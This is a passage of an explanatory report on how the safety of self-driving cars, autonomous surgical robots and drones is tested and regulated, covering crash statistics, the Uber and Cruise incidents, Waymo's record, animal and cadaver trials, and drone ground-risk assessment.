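These distances are tiny compared with the 275 million miles needed to compare death rates, and short even for comparing injury rates. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash rule out only rates above about 60 per million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so a car with about 16 times that rate could still drive 50,000 miles without one. Miles driven with a safety driver are even weaker evidence of how the car would do alone.

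The DMV therefore relies heavily on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. The department can bring in outside experts to review the safety case. Before granting a deployment permit, the department must find that the vehicle poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that term, as the law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

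A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026) describes the CPUC's pilot and deployment programmes, each of which has a version with a driver and one without. Companies in the pilot cannot charge fares (CPUC, 2026). On 14 August 2026, the CPUC approved a Waymo request, which allows the company to sell driverless rides in 18 counties (Electrek, 2026). Tesla runs a "Robotaxi" service in the Bay Area with a human in the driver's seat, under the same kind of permit as a limousine company, so it doesn't have to file the safety reports that Waymo does.

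### The UN regulation

The UN's approach puts even less weight on fixed tests. It requires monitoring after release and an audit of the company's safety management, as well as simulation, track tests and road trials. One of the officials who led the drafting said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, UN News reports.

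This is a reasonable response to the mileage problem, but it means regulators will get some of the evidence only after the cars are in use, and they depend on companies to report it fully.

The regulation is not yet in force. Countries voted in June 2026 to adopt identical rules under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave members of the 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

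### Tempe and the safety driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data and published its report in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and switched classifications several times. With each switch it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the car's path. It could not classify anyone away from a crosswalk as a pedestrian.

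The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, because false alarms had been making the cars brake hard. The pause was meant to give the software time to check the hazard, or the safety driver time to take over. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently.

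The safety driver had been looking at her phone until about a second before the crash, and she took the wheel too late to prevent it. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, but also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a failure to guard against complacency. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Its system also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. In Volvo's later simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

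Uber's engineers had designed the software assuming that the driver would handle emergencies, but after many uneventful trips the driver evidently expected the software to handle them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The more reliable an automatic system is, the less its human supervisor has to do, and people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, volunteers who watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps began to miss more of them within half an hour.

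If the software fails f times per mile and the driver misses a share m of those failures, a road test exposes the public to f × m uncorrected failures per mile. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that early software fails once every 10 miles and an alert driver misses one failure in 1,000. One failure then goes uncorrected every 10,000 miles. A later version fails only once every 10,000 miles, but its bored driver misses one failure in ten, so one goes uncorrected every 100,000 miles. In this example, making the software 1,000 times better makes the test only ten times safer. If the driver of the improved car missed every failure, one would go uncorrected every 10,000 miles, the same rate as with the early software.

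A second crew member, a camera that detects when the driver looks away, and shorter shifts can all keep m down. Even with these measures, when a driver takes over, no one sees what the car would have done. Developers can simulate the next few seconds, but the result depends on the simulator. California used to require companies to report how often the automated mode disengaged, including when test drivers took over. Cautious drivers take over more often, so a low count could reflect either a good car or a less cautious driver. Under the 2026 rules, companies instead report system failures, hard braking during tests, and cars that get stuck in traffic.

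### San Francisco and the movement after the crash

Removing the safety driver removes this problem, but the software then has to handle everything, including the aftermath of a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then drove off with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching over 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

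Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find out why. The software had wrongly detected a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over and clear the lane after a minor side impact, which is usually sensible. The software had also lost track of the woman, although her legs were still in view of a side camera.

This was a failure of test coverage, because Cruise's tests had not exposed the car's inability to distinguish a scrape with another vehicle from a person under its wheels. A scenario that ends at the first impact cannot reveal this kind of fault, and ordinary driving was unlikely to reveal it either. In its recall notice, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of meeting such a case over that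 distance is between 5% and 39%, so the fault could easily have gone undetected for much longer. Cruise changed the software on 950 cars so that they would remain stationary in such cases.

Cruise's account of the crash damaged its business more than its software did. The DMV said Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which investigated for Cruise, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators over a poor internet connection. Staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it and left the regulators to notice it. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise never got them back, and General Motors later stopped funding the service.

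A regulator deciding whether to expand a trial needs to know what went wrong in the previous stage, and often only the company has the recording. If the DMV had known only about the first impact, it might have concluded that a human driver had caused an unavoidable accident. Until 2026, California's rules didn't require crash reports from companies at the deployment stage, although federal rules did. The state now requires them at every stage.

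The DMV also had no formal way to reverse an expansion gradually. That August, after Cruise cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. Under the new rules, it can impose limits on a company's fleet size, areas, speeds or weather conditions.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the largest public record of driverless operation. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes its cars had with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same places.

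| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Crash in which any airbag opened | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are approximate and use the exact Poisson method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a count. They treat the human rate as known, which matters little because that rate is based on billions of miles. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because there were only three such crashes, but even its lower end is a large improvement.

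The human benchmark comes from police crash records in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, not motorways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. The benchmark counts each vehicle in a crash separately. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Comparing a robotaxi's crash rate with the first figure would make the robotaxi look twice as dangerous as it is.

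Waymo raises the human injury crash rate because official estimates suggest that people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo, since the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% without it. Waymo doesn't apply it to the figures for airbags and serious injuries. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, used the same approach for the cars' first 56.7 million miles.

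The human drivers in these comparisons include drunk people and people in old cars, which could make self-driving cars look safer than they are. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re addressed the age of the cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than human drivers of recent car models. Nobody has a good comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because there are no records of how many miles they drive.

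The improvement varies by type of crash. Injury crashes at junctions fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. The count includes crashes regardless of fault, so many of these could be human drivers hitting a Waymo car from behind. Even then, the software could be partly responsible, because a car that brakes unexpectedly can cause such crashes.

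The results for single cities need more caution. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had about a one-in-seven chance of having none.

Deaths are still too rare to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo does not report deaths separately because its mileage is too low for a statistically significant result. At the national rate in the RAND study, human drivers would be expected to cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous would have at most one death over that distance about 20% of the time. The rate on city streets may differ from the national one, but that would not change the conclusion much. Waymo's record on serious injuries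 makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't prove it.

The record also averages over many versions of the software and provides little evidence about new conditions. None of the five areas has much snow, and the comparison leaves out motorways. The record does not apply to other companies either. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, so nobody can calculate crash rates for firms that keep their mileage private.

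### Faults that appeared in service

Some dangerous behaviour doesn't appear in crash statistics. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. The school district in Austin, whose buses carry cameras, reported in autumn 2025 that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. The cars hit no one, so none of these cases would count as a crash.

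Waymo updated its software, but the district recorded further violations after the company said it had done so. In December 2025 Waymo issued a formal recall of more than 3,000 cars and carried it out as a software update. Federal investigators were already looking into the problem, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. Stopped school buses are common, so any developer could have foreseen the problem and included them in a simulator. The failed first fix shows why a company needs new evidence after a repair, which a fleet that seldom meets stopped buses will take a while to collect.

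A power cut in San Francisco the same month exposed a different kind of fault when traffic lights went out and Waymo cars stopped in the road. The company later updated the cars to handle such blackouts better, according to the California State Assembly. The rule of three assumes independent trials, but a blackout can stop many cars at once, just when emergency crews need the streets. Millions of miles driven on ordinary days are weak evidence about that risk. California now requires companies to report whether several of their cars got stuck at the same time.

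### Bystanders who never agreed

Volunteers in a medical trial agree to take part and can withdraw. A robotaxi passenger makes a similar choice, but a cyclist in the next lane does not. Herzberg had no reason to know that the approaching car was being tested. On this view, companies are testing a product on people who never consented and who can avoid the test only by staying off the road.

Cyclists are not asked to consent to sharing the road with learner drivers. Public authorities license learners on everyone's behalf, and supporters of road testing can argue that a permit for self-driving cars works the same way. But authorities may disagree with each other. In January 2023 San Francisco's transportation authority asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to reject Waymo's plan to operate commercially throughout the city, citing emergency calls about driverless cars that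 had blocked streets. The CPUC let both Waymo and Cruise expand that August. Passers-by had few ways to refuse to take part, and some activists immobilised the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets.

Companies also reply that delaying release leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves (2017) compared releasing cars that are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones, and found that early release usually saved more lives. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which means about 35,000 deaths at the death rate used in the study. Cars that were 20% safer would prevent about 7,000 of those deaths if they replaced every human driver.

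A trial fleet would save far fewer lives. At 100 million miles a year, the same cars would prevent about one death every five years. Slowing a trial therefore leads to few extra deaths directly, and to many only if it delays widespread use. The argument also depends on the cars being safer than human drivers, which the trial is meant to test. If they are more dangerous, releasing them early would increase deaths.

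Benefits to future travellers do not obviously justify putting cyclists at extra risk today. The case for testing is much stronger if the cars are no more dangerous to cyclists than the human drivers they replace. Waymo can now argue this for ordinary streets in its five areas, where its cars have had 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers would have had. Uber had no comparable evidence in 2018, and Waymo's record is little evidence that its cars would be as safe during their first winter in a snowy city.

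## Surgical robots: from bench to animal to patient

Patients can give informed consent to an experimental surgical robot only if they know roughly how large the risk is, so researchers have to learn a good deal about the robot before it operates on anyone. They test it on a series of stand-ins for the patient, starting with software and ending with live animals and human cadavers.

*Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, compares the surgical instrument to a car and the patient's anatomy to the road. The anatomy is the harder part because organs differ between patients, have similar textures, change shape when touched, and move with breathing and digestion.

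### Levels of autonomy

Most surgical robots are not agents. A surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of handles, and the robot's arms copy the movements inside the patient. Researchers grade surgical robots on a scale of six levels, which *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* lists and *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* describes from level 1 upwards:

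- Level 0: no autonomy.
- Level 1, robot assistance: the surgeon controls every movement, and the robot improves dexterity.
- Level 2, task autonomy: the robot carries out specific subtasks under supervision.
- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the robot performs an entire task while a surgeon watches and can intervene.
- Level 4, high autonomy: the robot performs a complete procedure with minimal human intervention.
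- Level 5, full autonomy: no human takes part.

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) graded the autonomy of all the surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They put 86% at level 1 and 6% at level 3.

Reviewers don't apply the scale consistently. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0, while *Surgery 4.0* finds level 4 already in routine use, in lasers that reshape the eye, robots that mill bone for joint implants, and machines that deliver radiation to brain tumours. In each case, a clinician approves a plan beforehand and the machine carries it out, making few decisions itself, on a target it can hold still or locate precisely. It is much harder for a robot to choose its own movements in soft, shifting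 tissue, and *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* found no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients.

### The stand-ins

| Stand-in | What it adds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Software simulator | Many cheap attempts that can hurt nobody | Real instruments, accurate soft tissue |
| Synthetic tissue | Real arms, cables and cameras | The layers and variety of real organs |
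| Removed animal organs | Real tissue that differs from one animal to the next | Bleeding, breathing, lasting consequences |
| Live animals | Bleeding, breathing, injuries that appear days later | Human anatomy and human disease |
| Human cadavers | Human anatomy, often altered by age and illness | Normal bleeding and breathing |
| First patients | Everything at once | Enough cases to measure rare harm |

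The order is only approximate. Researchers may need to test on both live pigs and human cadavers, because pigs don't have human anatomy and cadavers don't bleed as a patient would.

Soft tissue is difficult to simulate because it stretches, slips and tears. In *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*, Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues (2025) trained a video-generating model on recordings of a surgical robot to predict what the camera would show after each movement. They then tested three AI models that control the robot, each at two stages of training, on four needle and knot-tying tasks using synthetic pads. Each version attempted every task ten times on the real robot and from the same ten starting positions in the generated video.

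Models that did well in the simulator also tended to do well on the real robot, with a correlation of 0.72. But the simulated success rates were 14 percentage points too high on average. Sometimes the simulated video showed a needle jumping into a gripper that had missed it. When the team trained the simulator on successful attempts alone, the error grew to 32.5 points. Simulators trained on driving data have a similar weakness, because the data contains few crashes.

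A physics-based simulator made the opposite error. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) developed software that removes a rabbit's appendix with two robot arms. They compared 31 designs in simulation, running each one 16 times for up to 15 seconds. In 19% of its runs, the winning design pushed an instrument's shaft more than 10 mm away from the port where it enters the body, which could tear the opening. The team then ran this design on real arms with a rabbit cadaver for about 18 minutes. At the simulated rate, the shaft should have moved that far about 13 times, but it never did. The comparison is rough because the software often misjudged which stage of the operation it had reached on the real arms.

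In the same experiment, a tester who relied on a common proxy score would have picked the most dangerous version of the control model. Developers often score such models by how closely their movements match those of a human expert in recordings, without working out what the movements would lead to. Yee and colleagues found that this score improved as they retrained more of the model's vision system, while the share of simulated runs with a dangerous push rose from 6% to 69%.

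Researchers run fewer trials as the trials become more realistic. This team ran 496 simulated attempts and 15 sessions with a cadaver, and then operated on four live rabbits.

### Eight gallbladders

The leading experiment on removed organs comes from Johns Hopkins University and its partners. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to carry out the central part of a gallbladder removal, where the surgeon closes and cuts the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the artery that supplies the gallbladder.

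*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data. Two research assistants operated a da Vinci robot by hand on gallbladders from 34 pigs and recorded more than 18,000 short demonstrations, about 20 hours in total. Over 5,000 of these start with an instrument in the wrong place, so the system could learn to recover from mistakes. The team divided the task into 17 steps. The robot grasps the gallbladder, then places three clips on the first tube and cuts it, withdrawing its instrument after each of these four actions. It then does the same to the second tube.

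According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, SRT-H consists of two models. Every three seconds, the first model uses recent camera images to generate an instruction in words, either the next step or a correction such as moving the right arm to the right. The second turns that instruction into about two seconds of movement.

The system completed all 17 steps on eight gallbladders that it had not seen in training. It corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science. In one example on the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the clip applier reaches for both tubes at once before a correction redirects it to one. People loaded the clips and changed the tools. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon.

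Eight successes out of eight is a 100% success rate, but it is weak evidence about the true failure rate p. The formula for clean miles also gives the upper limit here, at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)^8 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

A robot that fails in 31% of operations could therefore have achieved this result. (The rule of three would give 3/8, or 38%, because it is inaccurate for so few trials.)

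Counting individual steps makes the record longer but no more informative. The robot completed 136 steps (8 operations of 17 steps each), which limits the failure rate per step to about 2.2% if the steps are independent. But an operation succeeds only if all 17 steps do, so the limit on the failure rate per operation is still about 31% (1 − 0.978^17). Human surgeons injure the main bile duct in roughly 3 of every 1,000 gallbladder removals. A robot would need about 1,000 operations without such an injury to show that its rate is no higher.

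The conditions were also easier than in a hospital. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the organs they obtained because of unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. A person had already cleared away the surrounding tissue until the duct and artery were plainly visible, and a clamp kept bile from leaking. In human patients, surgeons cause many of the worst injuries by mistaking the main bile duct for the cystic duct. Clearing the tissue lets them tell the two apart, so the experiment left out much of the most dangerous judgement in the operation.

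The team did try one unfamiliar condition by adding red dye to look like blood, and the robot still performed well. This tested whether the robot could recognise stained tubes, but not how it would respond to a bleeding artery, with blood covering the camera and the patient's blood pressure falling.

The self-corrections are also harder to interpret on a removed organ. They show that the system can detect its mistakes, as it would need to in a patient. But a wrong grasp that delays a bench trial by a few seconds might tear a patient's blood vessel before the system corrected it.

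### Live animals

STAR, an earlier robot from some of the same researchers, stitches together two cut ends of intestine. The stitches must be even and tight, or the contents of the intestine will leak into the abdomen. An early version did this in a live pig but needed a large incision and considerable human guidance, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. In 2022 a newer version operated on four live pigs through small incisions. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that it placed and spaced its stitches more consistently than expert surgeons did.

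Although STAR stitched consistently, it placed about 66% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt in later live tests, according to *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer*. Fierce Biotech's *Johns Hopkins’ AI-powered, voice-controlled robot performs autonomous surgery* points out that STAR also depended on specially marked tissue and a plan fixed in advance. SRT-H needed less preparation of this kind, but it operated only on dead tissue, whereas STAR operated on living animals. Neither result shows that one system could operate on a living body with as little preparation as SRT-H needed. Even if all four of the pig operations had gone perfectly, the failure rate could still be as high as 53%.

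A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong tested whether skills learned in simulation would work in a live animal. The university reports that the team's system pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel. Yee and colleagues describe these as assistive tasks and note that the system did not use electrosurgery, in which an electric current cuts or seals tissue. The test is encouraging evidence that skills for short tasks can transfer from simulation, but errors have more time to accumulate in a whole operation. If each of 17 steps worked 99% of the time, about one operation in six would fail.

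The most ambitious claim comes from the Shanghai manufacturer MicroPort MedBot, which told investors in its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* that its Toumai robot had completed the world's first autonomous animal operation driven by a large AI model. The announcement gives no figures for the experiment. The Daily Tribune's *Chinese Robot Makes History by Completing Autonomous Surgery Without Human Intervention* cites a company statement that dates the experiment to 24 December and describes bile duct surgery on a 30 kg pig.

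That headline seems to conflict with the figure in other reports. According to tech360.tv, the robot completed 88% of the surgical steps on its own, which leaves 12% for someone else. How much this matters depends on whether that person only changed instruments or made the most important decision of the operation, identifying the bile duct. Because the experiment involved one animal and there is no published account of the steps, it shows at most that such an operation is possible.

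Press coverage can also blur who is in control. In July 2026, researchers at the University of California San Diego reported that a humanoid robot had removed the gallbladders of two live pigs, but surgeons controlled it remotely throughout (Li, 2026, *US research team uses Unitree G1 humanoid robot to perform surgery*). Because the robot was teleoperated, the trial tested its hands but not its judgement.

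The rabbit experiment is more informative than most because the same team followed one design from simulation to a cadaver and then to live animals. The robot completed the appendix removal in three of four rabbits, including the cut with electric current. In the fourth, a safety limit on the arm's joints stopped the robot at handover, before the AI model had done anything, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits were alive a week later with no visible abnormality. With only four attempts, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 19% to 99%.

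Some parts of the system transferred to live animals much better than others. The design chosen in simulation worked, but the team had to train it again on 849 demonstrations from living rabbits. Earlier training on cadavers made little difference once there was enough live data. The component that recognised the stage of the operation from the camera image agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon had to press a key at each new stage. The cadaver tests had already exposed this fault, which the team might otherwise have discovered with an armed cutting instrument inside a living animal.

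Animal tests harm animals, which can't consent, so ethics committees have to approve them. One approved this study's use of eight live rabbits. The benefit to patients depends on how closely the animals resemble them. Cosmos notes that pigs are useful because their organs are similar to ours in shape and size. But research animals are usually young and healthy, whereas surgeons remove a person's gallbladder because it is diseased. Inflammation can thicken the tissue, stick organs together and hide the tubes. A robot that has practised only on healthy pigs therefore has a coverage gap in the cases that human surgeons find hardest.

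### When a simulation can replace a trial

Regulators need a way to decide how far to trust a simulator that may be 14 points too optimistic. In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40 (for verification and validation), a standard for deciding how far to trust computer models of medical devices. It requires more evidence for a model when a wrong answer would do more harm.

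Developers first state the question they want to answer and exactly how they will use the model to answer it, which the standard calls the context of use. They then rate the risk of relying on the model, based on how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more thoroughly they must check that the code solves its equations correctly, that the model's predictions match real measurements, and that those measurements are relevant to the intended use.

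The same simulator can therefore be good enough for one purpose and unacceptable for another. If a laboratory uses the simulator by Zbinden and colleagues to choose which of six models to try on a synthetic pad, a wrong choice wastes an afternoon, so a correlation of 0.72 is quite useful. But a wrong answer could kill someone if a company used the simulator to skip live animals and go straight to patients. The team also tested the simulator on three of the SRT-H tasks with removed pig tissue, where the robot succeeded in eight of nine simulated attempts and seven of nine real ones. Nine attempts are far too few to justify skipping live animals.

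The best-known case of a simulator replacing animal tests is that of the artificial pancreas, a device that measures blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes and decides how much insulin to give them. Too much insulin can be fatal, so developers used to test the control software on animals before trying it on people. Researchers at the Universities of Virginia and Padua built a simulator with 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children whose bodies respond differently to food and insulin. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of this software.

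That decision came ten years before V&V 40, but the same reasoning supports it. The simulator only had to predict blood sugar over hours or days, and its makers built it from detailed measurements of people. The animal tests it replaced were themselves imperfect, because animals handle insulin differently and a few of them can't represent the range of human patients. Most importantly, success in the simulator led only to small clinical trials, in which staff watched each patient's blood sugar and could give glucose if it fell. They would probably have discovered a mistake in the simulator before it did serious harm.

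After the regulator had accepted the simulator, its makers compared it with more patient data and revised how it handled low blood sugar, the most dangerous outcome.

No surgical simulator has comparable evidence behind it. Blood sugar is a single number that a sensor can record every few minutes for months, so modellers have plenty of data for checking their equations. Nobody has a similar record of how inflamed tissue tears under a gripper. Surgical simulators are more likely to be accepted first for narrow questions, such as whether two robot arms will collide.

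### The first patients

Before testing a high-risk experimental device on people in the United States, a company needs an investigational device exemption from the FDA, approval from an ethics board, and each patient's informed consent. MicroPort (2025) reports that in June 2025 a surgeon in Orlando used the Toumai robot under such an exemption to remove the prostate of a patient in Angola. The surgeon controlled the robot throughout, so the approval covered the risks of a long-distance connection, not those of an autonomous robot.

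Patients must be told that the device is experimental and what ordinary surgery would offer them instead. They can withdraw at any time before the operation, but once they are under anaesthetic, the surgeon has to decide for them whether to let the robot continue if something unexpected happens.

Surgical researchers expand the use of a new technique in stages, following the IDEAL framework (idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study) that they published in 2009. One surgeon tries the technique on one patient or a handful, then refines it on a few dozen. More surgeons and hospitals then join to settle how to perform it and whom it suits. Researchers compare it with standard treatment only after these stages, preferably in a randomised trial, and then keep registers to catch rare or late harm. Robotaxi use also expands gradually, but California's permits set a number of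 miles, whereas researchers use each IDEAL stage to answer a different question.

Trials also need stopping rules, which researchers set in advance so that enthusiasm can't influence the decision later. Suppose that 2% of ordinary operations lead to a serious complication, and that a 20-patient trial will stop at the second serious complication. A robot as safe as a human surgeon has a 6% chance of triggering the rule by bad luck, while a robot that seriously harms 20% of patients has a 93% chance. But a robot that seriously harms 5%, two and a half times the ordinary rate, has only a 26% chance, so it would usually pass. Stopping rules in small trials therefore protect patients from very dangerous robots, but researchers will usually have to detect moderately dangerous ones at later stages.

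They also work only if researchers space out the early operations so that harm from one has time to appear before the next. A leaking duct may take days to make a patient ill, so a team that operates on five people in one morning could injure all five before it learns of the first injury.

During each operation, the main safeguard is a surgeon who is ready to take over. Surgical robots have an advantage over cars because they can often stop and keep still. In *Modular magnetic soft robotic catheter enables visualized intervention in the pancreatobiliary tree* (2026), a catheter threads itself into the opening of the bile duct while a doctor supervises. If the doctor interrupts, the system goes into a safe hold, and the doctor can let it resume, steer it by hand or move its control magnet out of the way. A hold is less useful if an artery is already bleeding, because the surgeon may have to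 remove the robot's instruments and open the abdomen, which can take minutes. A surgeon who has watched many uneventful operations may also be as slow to react as the safety driver in Tempe.

Even an attentive surgeon may be too late to prevent an injury. The controller in the rabbit experiment allowed instruments to move at up to 50 mm per second. If a surgeon takes one second to notice an error and react, the tip could travel 50 mm, which is longer than many people's cystic duct.

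Automatic limits have to prevent harm during that second. Yee and colleagues set their robot to abort if a shaft strayed more than 5 mm from its entry point, and under the AI model's control no shaft strayed more than 0.84 mm. The cutting current came on only if five checks passed, including that the jaws were closed and that the operator was holding a switch. The jaws were closed in every sample recorded during nearly 11 seconds of cutting. But none of these checks could detect whether the jaws had closed on the right tissue, so the surgeon still had to watch for that on the screen.

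## Drones: limiting what a failure can hit

A surgical robot has to work close to a patient, but drone developers can choose to fly where there is almost nobody to hit. They can therefore test a real drone in real wind before they understand its behaviour well. If the software fails over an empty field, they usually lose only the aircraft, and they can study the wreck. When aviation authorities decide which flights to allow, they consider both how often a drone is likely to crash and how many people would be underneath.

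### The ground-risk formula

The expected number of deaths on the ground per flight hour is

D = λ × ρ × A × k

where λ is the number of crashes per flight hour, ρ is the number of people per square metre, A is the area that a crash strikes, and k is the chance that a person in that area dies. *Third Party Risk Modelling and Assessment for Safe UAV Path Planning* (2021) derives a formula of this kind from a chain of three events: the drone fails, it hits someone, and the impact kills them.

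Suppose that a drone crashes once in 10,000 hours over a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, or 0.001 per square metre. Each crash strikes 5 square metres and kills 30% of the people there. Then

D = 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 × 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

or about one death in 6.7 million flight hours. Over farmland with 10 people per square kilometre, the same drone would cause 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour. Moving the flight cuts the risk a hundredfold without any improvement to the drone.

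The crash rate is usually the least certain of the four numbers. According to *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace* (2022), researchers have often taken it from expert opinion, with values between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per flight hour. Engineers can calculate the area a crash would strike more reliably, from the drone's size, speed and angle of impact. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) models the crash of a fixed-wing aircraft, which strikes a larger area than other types, so it expects to overestimate the area rather than underestimate it.

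The formula can also be turned round to show how much testing a flight requires. European rules aim for less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Dividing that target by the expected deaths per crash gives the highest crash rate allowed, and the rule of three then gives the number of hours without a crash that would demonstrate it with 95% confidence. For the drone in the example:

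| People per km² | Expected deaths per crash | Highest crash rate allowed | Crash-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000015 | 1 in 15 hours | 45 |
| 1,000 | 0.0015 | 1 in 1,500 hours | 4,500 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 1 in 15,000 hours | 45,000 |

Demonstrating the same target by counting deaths would take 3 million flight hours without a death. Testers can avoid most of that flying by counting crashes, which are much more common, and calculating how many deaths would follow. This method is more reliable for drones than for cars because every death in the drone formula comes from the kind of crash that testers count.

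A company can also test in the table's settings one at a time. After 45 crash-free hours over a fenced range with nobody in it, the company has evidence that the drone is safe enough to fly over farmland. Even at the highest crash rate consistent with those 45 hours, another 4,500 hours over farmland would cause an average of 0.0045 deaths, which is about a 1 in 220 chance of a death. If the drone doesn't crash in that time, the company has evidence that it is safe enough to fly over the suburb.

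A crash rate measured over farmland can be used for a suburb only if the drone crashes no more often over the suburb. Its motors should wear out at the same rate in both places. But buildings disturb the wind and block satellite signals, and a test over open fields would miss the failures this causes. One study cited in *Risk Analysis of Unmanned Aerial System Operations in Urban Airspace* assumed that drones crash ten times as often over cities as over suburbs. If that is right, flying over a city ten times as densely populated as a suburb would raise the death rate a hundredfold.

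### The SORA method

Many countries make these judgements using a standard procedure called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It covers flights that are too risky for the general rules on small drones but don't need the full certification required for a passenger aircraft. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed SORA with help from drone companies. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) lists officials from the United States, China and Brazil among its contributors. The EU's version appears in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), and the United Kingdom has its own.

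The operator first describes the flight, including the block of air the drone is supposed to stay inside. This block serves much the same purpose as a robotaxi's operating domain. The operator also adds a buffer on the ground around the block, where the drone should come down if it leaves.

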